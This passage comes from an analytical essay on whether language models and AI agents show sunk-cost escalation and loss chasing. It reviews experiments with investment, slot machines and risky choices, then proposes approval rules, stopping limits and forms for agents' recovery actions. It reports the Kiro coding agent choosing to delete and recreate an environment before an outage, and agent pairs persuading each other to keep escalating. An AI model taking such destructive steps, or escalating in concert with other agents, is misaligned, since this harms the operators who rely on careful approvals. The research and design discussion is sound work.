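The students in Staw's experiment gave a failing division far more money if they had chosen it themselves. The model gave a failing division about half a million dollars less if it had made the choice itself, a small but statistically significant difference. In the 500 trials in which the model's own choice had failed, it never gave that division more than $8 million.

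Barkett and colleagues call this rational, although Staw's story has no forecasts, so no allocation is clearly correct. Responsibility for the first choice did not make the model escalate, but the instructions may have contributed to this. Staw had students write their names on each page to make them feel responsible. Barkett and colleagues instead warned the model that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. They gave no such warning to the model that inherited the choice, and the warning could itself encourage cuts to a failing division.

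In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and now proposed either reinvesting in the same division or moving the money to the other one.

| Result of the first investment | Support when the plan was to reinvest | Support when the plan was to move the money |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.6% | 85.8% |
| Bad | 0% | 12.6% |

The 0% may overstate the model's resistance to escalation, because after bad results the model also rejected the opposite plan about seven times in eight. It may have objected to both plans, perhaps because it preferred to split the money. The figures after good results are harder to explain. As an investor, the model gave a successful division 72% of the money, yet as an adviser it usually backed a plan to take money away from one. The paper labels all four figures as support for escalation, even when the plan was to move the money,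 so the scoring may not match the labels. This uncertainty matters because, of the four roles, an adviser judging someone else's failing plan is the closest to an AI system making proposals to an approver.

### Pairs of models and loaded roles

In the third study, two AI agents exchanged three rounds of messages before the final decision in each of 500 trials, always after the first investment had failed. When the agents were peers who decided jointly, they escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%). When one was a vice-president who decided alone and the other was an assistant, they escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%).

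Both arrangements allowed the same amount of discussion, so the length of discussion can't explain the gap between them. It might explain part of the difference from the first study, in which a single model answered without any discussion. The published averages for how the pairs divided the money can't be right, because the two groups' averages are the same numbers as their escalation rates and don't fit the overall average. The escalation counts match the reported statistical test, so the mistake seems to affect only the averages. Without correct averages, it is hard to tell how much extra money the pairs committed.

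Some systems have one agent check another's work, as the SENTINEL-RL security system does before it contains a threat. An approver may find a plan more convincing when two agents agree on it. If agents persuade each other to continue, their agreement should count for less, but this inference is based on one model and one investment problem.

In the fourth study, o4-mini played a vice-president who had championed one division for more than 20 years. The division was declining while its rival gained ground. The character owned stock options tied to the failing division, feared losing his job, was getting divorced and had to pay for a child's university education. On average, the model gave the failing division 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and it gave at least 60% in more than 97% of the 2,000 trials.

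Barkett and colleagues ran no version without the pressures, so they compared this average with an even split, and we can't tell how much the divorce, the stock options or the long history contributed. The stock options also gave the character a personal reason to favour the failing division, as in gambling for resurrection, so the model may simply have played a self-interested executive accurately. Its answers were also repetitive, which makes the 2,000 trials much less informative than answers from 2,000 people would be. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.6%, so roughly a quarter of the trials or more must have produced each of those exact figures.

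*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) provides further evidence that an assigned role can make a model persist. In its simulated stock market, trading agents given a strong aversion to losses were more likely to keep the same trading style after losing money than agents given a weak one. The effect appeared in every model tested, though it was weaker in DeepSeek.

Coding agents are unlikely to receive instructions about a divorce, but a company might tell one that it "owns" a migration and must see it through. None of these studies tested whether such a mild role has any effect.

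### When the model knows the experiment

Language models learn from text that describes famous psychology experiments and their results. A model that recognises Staw's task might give the answer that a textbook recommends. Barkett and colleagues made the task easy to recognise by keeping Staw's two divisions and setting the investments in 1967 and 1972.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested for this by running classic experiments in several versions. The prompts either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and used either the textbook story or an invented one with the same structure. In a conformity test, scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the task looked routine, but did so in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment.

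Bose found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B in any version of the test, including those with invented business projects, so recognition of a famous story is unlikely to explain the result. In the human studies that Bose used for comparison, the share of people who continued was about 35 percentage points higher after an earlier investment. Bose tested only one model on sunk cost but cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible effects in eight others.

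A larger set of tests is less informative on this point. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models released in 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model answered pairs of questions that differed only in whether they contained material likely to bias the answer. Sunk cost was one of 30 biases in a group about judgement and decisions. Across that group, the biasing material moved answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. These averages don't show whether sunk cost had any effect, because a model could respond strongly to one bias and not at all to another.

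A test in which models pursue a goal over many steps is closer to a half-finished plan. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game about collecting animals in which people tend to stick with a goal longer than they should. Most models differed from people in how strongly they stuck to a goal, though some came close. The human data were already public, so the models that came close may have done so because they had seen the data in training.

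### Models at a slot machine

The sunk-cost experiments test whether a model will continue a plan. They don't show whether it will choose a riskier action after losing, which gambling tasks measure more directly.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine: the small open models Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, plus Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Each game started with $100. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so a dollar bet returned 90 cents on average, and the best choice was to stop at once. In some games every bet was $10, while in others the model could bet between $5 and $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind, with prompts that varied in the details they included about goals, odds and prizes.

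All six models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bets. Their bankruptcy rates ranged from 0% to 3.1% with fixed bets and from 5% to 72% with variable bets. Llama had the largest increase, from 0.4% to 72.3%.

To measure loss chasing, Lee and colleagues used the share of its balance that a model bet. If r is the share bet in a round that lost and r′ the share bet in the next round, the score for that loss is:

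max(0, (r′ − r)/r)

They then averaged the scores over all losses that were followed by another bet. A model that bets $10 out of $100, loses, and bets $10 again has gone from betting 10% of its balance to betting 11.1%, so it scores 0.11 without raising its bet. If it had bet $50 both times, it would score 1, because the second $50 is its whole balance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the score as a measure of exposure to risk after a loss, not purely of larger bets.

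After a single loss, the share of the balance that the models bet rose by an average of 58% with variable bets and 10% with fixed ones. After a single win, it rose by 28% with variable bets. An unknown part of the rise after losses came from the smaller balance, which makes the same bet a larger share. A win enlarges the balance, so the models must have raised some bets in dollars after winning. Counting every decrease as zero also inflates these averages. A model that bet 10% or 20% of its balance at random would show an average rise of 25% after losses, even if losses had no effect on its bets. The experiment is good evidence that these models gambled badly when they could set their own bets, but weaker evidence that losses were the reason.

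Another test came closer to isolating the choice made after a loss. Lee and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B more freedom in stages.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The game sets a $70 bet every round | 2% |
| The model picks a bet of up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to $70 every round | 85% |
| The model picks a new bet every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

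Lee and colleagues conclude that bankruptcy rises because the model can choose again after a loss, but longer play could also explain the rise. When the game fixed the bet at $70, the model usually stopped after its first loss, and a player with $100 who loses $70 can't cover another $70 bet. When the model could change its bet, it played about 16 rounds, which gave it more time to go bankrupt in a losing game. However, in a separate test, three other models went bankrupt more often with flexible bets even after wagering the same total amount, which suggests that longer play isn't the whole explanation.

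An agent that can revise its repair after every failure resembles the model that picks a new bet each round. Each new attempt may look reasonable by itself to both the agent and an approver, while the attempts together put more and more data at risk.

Goals had a clearer effect on how much risk the models took. In a second game, the models could stop or choose among three losing gambles. The most and least variable gambles had the same expected loss, so choosing the more variable one raised the risk of ruin without improving the average result. When the prompt asked models to set their own target, they chose the most variable gamble 38% to 42% of the time, compared with 26% to 32% otherwise. The bankruptcy rate nearly doubled, from about 19% to 36%. The models also tended to raise their targets as they played.

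An agent told to recover all the missing data also has a target, and only the risky repair might reach it. Lee and colleagues' models, though, set their own targets. In the slot machine experiments, an instruction to maximise expected value reduced the harm from flexible betting. The exact instructions a company gives its agent may therefore matter as much as the loss.

### Losses that are still open

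People in several experiments took more risk after a loss that was still open than after one they had settled, a pattern called the realisation effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for this effect in language models in *Representation Without Control*. They gave 25 models descriptions of casino sessions with different results, then asked each model for its next wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and its appetite for risk on a five-point scale. This produced more than 53,000 usable wagers.

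The models' wagers changed with the descriptions but did not follow the human pattern. Compared with breaking even, the models wagered more after large paper losses and less after small ones. They also wagered more after larger realised losses than after a small realised loss. In the Swiss casino records, by contrast, players who had lost heavily took less risk on their next visit. Walsh and Barkett used a different baseline for each kind of loss, so their main comparisons don't directly show whether a paper loss leads to a larger wager than a realised loss of the same size.

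The researchers also found that the internal activity of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, differed depending on whether a prompt described an open or a settled result. The difference also appeared in prompts they had not used to find it. But adding this pattern to the model's activity as it answered barely changed its bets. The model could therefore represent a loss as settled without that representation having much effect on how it bet.

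Lee and colleagues found something similar in two models. One pattern helped predict risky bets but did not change them when added to the models' activity. Adding another pattern, built from the difference between the models' bold and cautious rounds, did change the bets. The behavioural result matters more for operations. A company can't assume that marking a loss as final in an agent's instructions will make the agent more careful, even if closing an account has that effect on some people.

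### Reasoning models and known odds

Most of the models that gambled badly were small or old. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models, some of them newer, with 360 people. The models and people chose between pairs of risky options, described as gains in some versions and as losses in others. The paper also compared each model with a hypothetical chooser that always picks the option with the higher expected value.

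The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their choices closely matched the imaginary chooser's, with correlations between 0.86 and 1, and changed little when the options were described as losses instead of gains. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5 and responded to the wording more strongly than the people did. Comparisons of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for much of the difference.

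In the example of the ten missing hours, Tversky and Kahneman's value function predicts that an approver will accept the repair once its chance of success reaches either 54% or 70%, depending on the reference point. An AI model that ignores whether results appear as gains or losses would use the same threshold in both cases, which would be 58% if it also maximised expected value. But a conversational model might recommend the repair after reading "ten hours lost" and the restore after reading "five hours recoverable". The approver would probably have read the same words, so the incident report could lead both of them to favour the same option.

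In half of the conditions, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past results, so the models had to work out the odds themselves. All the leading models then moved away from maximising expected value. The change was modest for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but large for conversational models and most of the open reasoning models. This version is closer to an incident, where an agent usually has a log of earlier repairs but no stated chance of success.

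The study used only three basic pairs of options, and none of the choices followed a loss. It shows that reasoning models can resist the effect of wording, but it did not test whether earlier losses affect them. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee good choices in every role, since o4-mini is a reasoning model and escalated heavily in pairs and as the troubled vice-president.

### Agents at work

None of these experiments asked an agent to choose between recovery actions on a live system. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* varied the work histories that AI search agents received, and it warns that someone could use such histories to steer agents towards wrong answers. Those agents worked with made-up documents and had nothing to repair. A recovery agent may also start with a work history if its instructions include every fix the team has already tried.

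Researchers could test this directly with the missing-data example. They would ask an agent to recommend either the restore or the repair, vary the repair's chance of success from 50% to 80%, and record where the recommendation changed. In a second version, nothing would have gone wrong, and the two options would offer the same gains in hours from a routine job. If the agent recommended the repair at a lower chance of success after the loss, that would be evidence of break-even seeking. Half the prompts could state the odds, and the other half could supply a log of past repairs. The researchers would need many different incidents, because running a single prompt thousands of times adds little information if the model repeats its answers.

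Real incidents seldom allow such a comparison. In December 2025, AWS had an outage involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Financial Times reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon blames misconfigured access. Both accounts could be true, since an agent can choose a bad action and also have permissions it should not have had.

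The reported facts don't show that an earlier loss led Kiro to propose deleting the environment. The interruption came after the deletion, so it can't have caused the choice. Kiro may have been responding to an earlier fault, but it might have proposed the same drastic step without one. Engineers often rebuild cloud environments from saved instructions, and an agent could treat deletion as routine if it had misjudged what would be destroyed.

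The case doesn't show that an approver was biased either. If misconfigured access let Kiro act without the intended check, no one may have decided whether to approve the deletion. If an engineer did approve it, we would still need to know what information about the risks the request included and whether the engineer was trying to recover from an earlier loss.

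## What reduces break-even seeking and escalation in approvals?

A company can decide before an incident who approves recovery actions, what that person reads, and when a recovery attempt has to stop. Researchers have tested several such arrangements on gamblers, investors and managers, but apparently not on people approving an AI system's recovery plan, so we can only infer how each one would work in an approval.

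### Stopping rules set in advance

Someone who sets a stopping rule before anything goes wrong has no loss to win back and no past work to defend. For example, before a repair begins, an approver could write down that the AI agent may run its script twice and that the team will restore the backup if both attempts fail.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) compared such plans with what people later did. They began with records of 187,521 customers of an online brokerage, who mostly traded on currency movements. For every position they opened, customers had to set a loss and a gain at which the brokerage would close it, but they could later move either limit or close the position themselves.

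About 46% of customers usually planned a smaller loss limit than gain limit, and 32% usually planned the reverse. But customers most often moved the loss limit further away when they were losing, and sold before reaching the gain limit when they were winning. After adjusting for borrowed money, the median position's gain limit was 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit when it opened, but 5.5 points smaller by the time it closed.

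Traders may have good reasons to change a plan, such as news about a currency. Heimer and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which participants could bet 50 cents at even odds for up to 26 rounds. One group had to commit to limits on losses and gains before playing. Of those who then chose to play, 84% set a lower limit for losses than for gains, with averages of $4.20 and $7.99. Participants in another group, who played without limits, were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it.

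Participants were 13 percentage points more likely to start betting if they could bind themselves to their plans, which suggests that some people know they won't keep to them otherwise. But in a further experiment with 149 people, participants were about as willing to start when they could override their limits as when they couldn't. Of those who could override their limits and reached one, 80.7% carried on betting. That figure includes people who had reached their gain limit, so it doesn't measure loss chasing alone. The bets were also fair, so carrying on didn't lose them money on average.

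Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment", and it suggests that a limit the approver can override may be worse than no limit. For example, a company might let an agent attempt a risky repair because the plan allows at most two attempts, and then approve a third and a fourth. The limit would hold better if the agent lost its access to the database after the second failure, or if only someone not involved in the incident could approve more attempts.

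A binding limit can also force the wrong choice, especially if it counts what the team has already spent. In the migration that the company no longer needs, finishing is better than rolling back once fewer than three hours of work remain. A rule to roll back after 60 hours would force a rollback even with two hours left, wasting an hour on average. A limit on the remaining hours avoids this mistake, but those hours have to be estimated, and a team that wants to finish may estimate too low.

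### Who should set the limit?

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to make people respond to bad news about a losing project. The most effective were making a bad result less threatening to the decision maker, setting minimum targets beforehand, and judging people on how they decided instead of how things turned out. A minimum target for the migration might be that 40% of the records have moved correctly by the 20th hour. If they haven't, the team rolls back.

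Later work casts doubt on self-imposed targets. Boulding (1997) studied managers deciding whether to continue with a new product and found that stopping rules they set themselves helped little. The managers distorted new information to make the launch look more successful than it was, and they found it hard to define an accurate rule for a complex situation. An informed rule from an outside source reduced both the distortion and the tendency to continue.

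*Competitive Escalation and Interventions* reports three experiments in which 1,229 people could escalate in a competition. Setting a personal limit on when to leave again did not reduce escalation, but learning what had happened to other people did. This may not apply to incidents, which have no rival bidder, but approvers could easily read accounts of earlier recoveries that went on too long.

Someone who isn't running the migration should probably set its target, using a figure that is hard to reinterpret, such as the number of records that pass an automatic check. But an outsider knows less about the work and might set a target that assumes steady progress. A sound migration could miss that target if the most difficult records come first.

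### Less threatening evaluation

An approver who expects to be blamed if a plan is abandoned has a personal reason to continue it, as in gambling for resurrection. A company could weaken that reason by telling the approver that the plan was sensible when it began, and by reviewing how they compared the options instead of whether the recovery worked.

Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested the first of these measures on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. Participants imagined that the firm had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget to win a customer who now seemed likely to choose a competitor. They could stop, or risk the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything. Stopping would lose $60,000, while continuing would lose $80,000 on average (0.8 × $100,000), so the gamble's only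 advantage was the chance to break even.

Barton and colleagues tested whether reducing the threat reduces escalation. Half the participants read that they or their predecessor had used good judgement and that stopping would save $40,000. The other half read that the decision had been poor, that the result might be a disaster, and that stopping meant accepting a $60,000 loss. They found no support for the idea, even with both changes combined. With about 60 people in each group, though, the study could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 25 percentage points or more in how many chose to stop.

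Judging people on how they decide has worked no better. Two later experiments followed Simonson and Staw's procedure closely, the second with more people and a stronger form of accountability, and neither showed any effect. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* suggests this may be because this kind of accountability needs time to work and should have more effect later in a project. If so, it might help with a migration that lasts for weeks but not with a one-hour outage.

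More supervision may help where reassurance does not. McNamara (2002) describes an experiment by Kirby and Davis (1998) in which closer monitoring reduced escalation. Close monitoring may also frighten approvers, but they have less reason to avoid a reckless repair if the company never blames anyone.

### Recording the damage as final

If the realisation effect extends to incidents, settling a loss should make an approver more cautious. A company could try this by having the approver sign a record of the damage, such as "Ten hours of data lost", before seeing any options. The approver would then consider each recovery action as a possible gain.

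Signing a record of a loss is a weak way to settle it, because no money changes hands. Charging the damage to the team's budget before the next decision would be closer to the experiments that worked, though nobody seems to have tried this in an incident.

If the record did work, it might overcorrect. In the missing-data example, it would raise the minimum chance of success the approver requires for the repair from 54% to 70%. The right minimum is 58%, so the threshold would go from four points too low to 12 points too high.

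A record that a loss is final could also be false. PocketOS recovered data that had seemed permanently lost, and a team that has recorded its data as lost may stop looking for it. But a company can truthfully record five hours of downtime as final and list the missing data as unresolved.

### Changing the approver

A new approver has no earlier decision to justify. During a long incident, a company could require a second engineer to approve any high-variance action after the first repair fails. It could also have someone outside the project decide whether a late migration continues.

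*Vicarious entrapment* lists three studies, including Staw's original, in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. McNamara reports that Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) reached a similar conclusion from field data on banks, where replacing top managers reduced commitment to failing courses of action. New managers may also bring a new strategy, so their lack of responsibility for old decisions may not be the cause.

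The experimental results are less consistent. In Barton and colleagues' experiment, half the participants read that a predecessor had authorised the spending, and the results only conditionally supported changing the decision maker. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (2022) tested the idea directly, and FORRT's database lists its results as mixed.

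*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) may explain why a new approver doesn't always help. In its two experiments, people who had made the first decision liked the chosen plan more than others did, and this preference accounted for the whole effect of responsibility on reinvestment. People who preferred the same plan but had not made the decision reinvested about as much. A new approver who already favours the AI agent's plan may therefore be no more willing to stop it than the person who approved it.

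People may still be less attached to a goal they inherit. Nickel and colleagues cite two experiments with 208 people by Lee and colleagues (2024, not the slot machine study). Escalation was highest when people had set the goal themselves, lower when someone had assigned it to them, and lowest when they had inherited it. Responsibility did not explain the difference. But people also respond to what others have spent, so a newcomer may hesitate to waste a colleague's work.

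The handover takes time and loses knowledge. The first approver may remember that an engineer doubted the newest backup, or that the last repair failed for a reason missing from the log. In the five-hour outage with a $50,000 penalty at six hours, the risky fix was the right choice, at an expected cost of $46,000. If all work stops for a 40-minute handover, even a successful half-hour fix will miss the deadline. The safe fix is then the best choice, at a total cost of about $63,000.

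A company could reduce this drawback by having the second approver observe from the start. The first approver could report test results and failed attempts without recommending a plan, since a recommendation might also pass on the first approver's preference.

### A short approval form

Approvers may try to break even, or carry on with a plan, partly because of how the request is written. A request that opens with ten lost hours or a migration that is 90% complete draws attention to the past. The request form could instead show only what each option would do from now on, next to the best alternative.

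According to *Neue Publikation zu Entscheidungshilfen bei Investitionsentscheidungen*, a notice from HHU Düsseldorf, Ohlert and Weißenberger (2020) found that simple warnings about sunk costs did not make people more willing to stop a failing project. Specific instructions for comparing an investment's future results did, provided that people relied on them at least moderately. Their reliance depended on how strongly they felt that stopping would waste earlier resources, so the instructions may fail for the people who most need them. An approval form should therefore include the comparison of future results, not just a warning to ignore past spending. In Kocher and colleagues' study, students also chose fewer poor gambles when they could see each option's expected value.

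Heimer and colleagues found that people's willingness to keep betting after a loss can depend on how they are asked. After a first bet, they asked 160 people for the most they were willing to lose and to gain in total. The answers implied that people would stop sooner after losses than after gains, as in the plans people make before betting. They did not differ clearly between those who had just lost and those who had just won. In the ordinary game, which had the same choices and odds, people chased losses.

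The form below is an untested proposal. It covers the company missing ten hours of data and uses an invented 55% chance that the repair will work.

| From this point on | Restore the backup | Repair in place |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | 5 hours recovered | 10 hours recovered |
| Worst result | 5 hours recovered | 2 more hours lost |
| Chance of the best result, and the reason for the estimate | Certain: the team has tested the backup | 55%: 11 of 20 similar repairs worked |
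| Average result | 5 hours recovered | 4.6 hours recovered |
| Chance of success needed to match the restore | Not applicable | 58% |
| Can the team undo it? | No | No |
| Penalty or deadline that changes the choice | None | None |
| Most further data the company will risk | None | 2 hours, so one run only |

Most of the form encourages the approver to measure gains and losses from the present, which could make them too cautious. The 58% line can help offset this because the figure is the same whatever reference point they use.

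Asking whether an action can be undone may help more than comparing averages. If the team can first copy both the damaged database and the backup, a failed repair loses only time, and the team can still restore five hours of data. Trying the repair first then recovers an average of 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.75 hours. Making the copies gains nearly three hours of data, compared with only 24 minutes from choosing correctly between the original options.

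The form leaves out hours already spent and the percentage complete. If a past overrun makes failure more likely, it belongs in the estimate of the chance of success. Adding every detail of the incident could increase escalation. Roetzel, Pedell and Groninger (2020), in *Information load in escalation situations*, found that people escalated least when they had a moderate amount of information.

Filling in a form takes time, and exact figures can make a poor estimate look reliable. If 11 of 20 repairs succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, and approval may be justified at one end of that range but not the other. The agent that proposes the repair would probably also supply the figures, and the AI models that Wang, Chen and colleagues tested often left out important recovery steps. Someone other than that agent should check at least the chance of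 success and the worst case.

### AI advice against escalation

A second AI system could check the form or argue for stopping. Since it has no career to protect, it might give an approver a comparison of future results that colleagues are reluctant to offer. It could report when a migration missed a target, or calculate how likely a repair must be to succeed to be worth approving.

In *The Role of AI Agents for De-Escalating Commitment in Digital Innovation Projects*, a paper for the ICIS information systems conference, Marx, Ampel and Lazarine (2021) proposed an experiment to test whether an AI decision aid reduces escalation. Participants, randomly assigned to conditions, would make decisions about a digital project in a fictional simulation. The researchers expected the aid's effect to depend on how much participants relied on it, and to vary with their personality and familiarity with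 AI.

The proposal by Marx and colleagues does not seem to have led to a completed trial, and Ampel's web page for it lists no results. Marx later studied escalation in a doctoral dissertation, *Escalation of Commitment in Information Systems Projects* (2023), which included a laboratory experiment that measured participants' emotions through their skin, heartbeat and facial expressions. Marx suggests that a computer system that adapts to such signals might reduce escalation, but the experiment did not test an AI adviser.

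An AI adviser could also make escalation worse. When Barkett and colleagues had two AI agents discuss a failing investment as equals, the pair nearly always escalated. An adviser that reads the same incident report as the agent that wrote the plan may also repeat that agent's mistakes. A calculator that fills in the average and the 58% line would give part of the benefit with less of this risk.

### When a rule blocks the right action

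Each of these remedies makes risky or continued action harder to approve, and sometimes that action is the right one. The repair that could avoid the $50,000 penalty has only a 40% chance of success. A rule against repairs with less than an even chance of succeeding would block it and cost the company $14,000 on average.

A company can write an exception for real thresholds, but approvers could use a loosely worded one to justify almost any gamble. Requiring a stated cost for missing the threshold would narrow the exception to cases such as a contractual penalty and exclude a monthly uptime target that has no penalty. The exception should also end once the threshold's deadline has passed.

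Blocking a good repair may affect later decisions too. In two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers, Nickel and colleagues found that those who had abandoned a promising project expected to regret giving up again. Among managers who focus strongly on possible gains, this expectation led to more escalation on the next failing project. If approvers react similarly, a rule that stops one sound recovery could make some of them more willing to press on in the next incident.

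*Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, 2017) suggests that when a situation may change unpredictably, people decide in advance when to think carefully, without fixing the decision itself. A recovery plan might say that if the first repair fails, the approver will stop and fill in a new form before approving anything else. The approver can still approve a second attempt when the facts support it, but will be choosing just after another loss, so this works best when the worst case is small or the team can undo the action. When a failed repair could destroy the only backup, the company has more reason to set a binding limit, even though it loses that flexibility.
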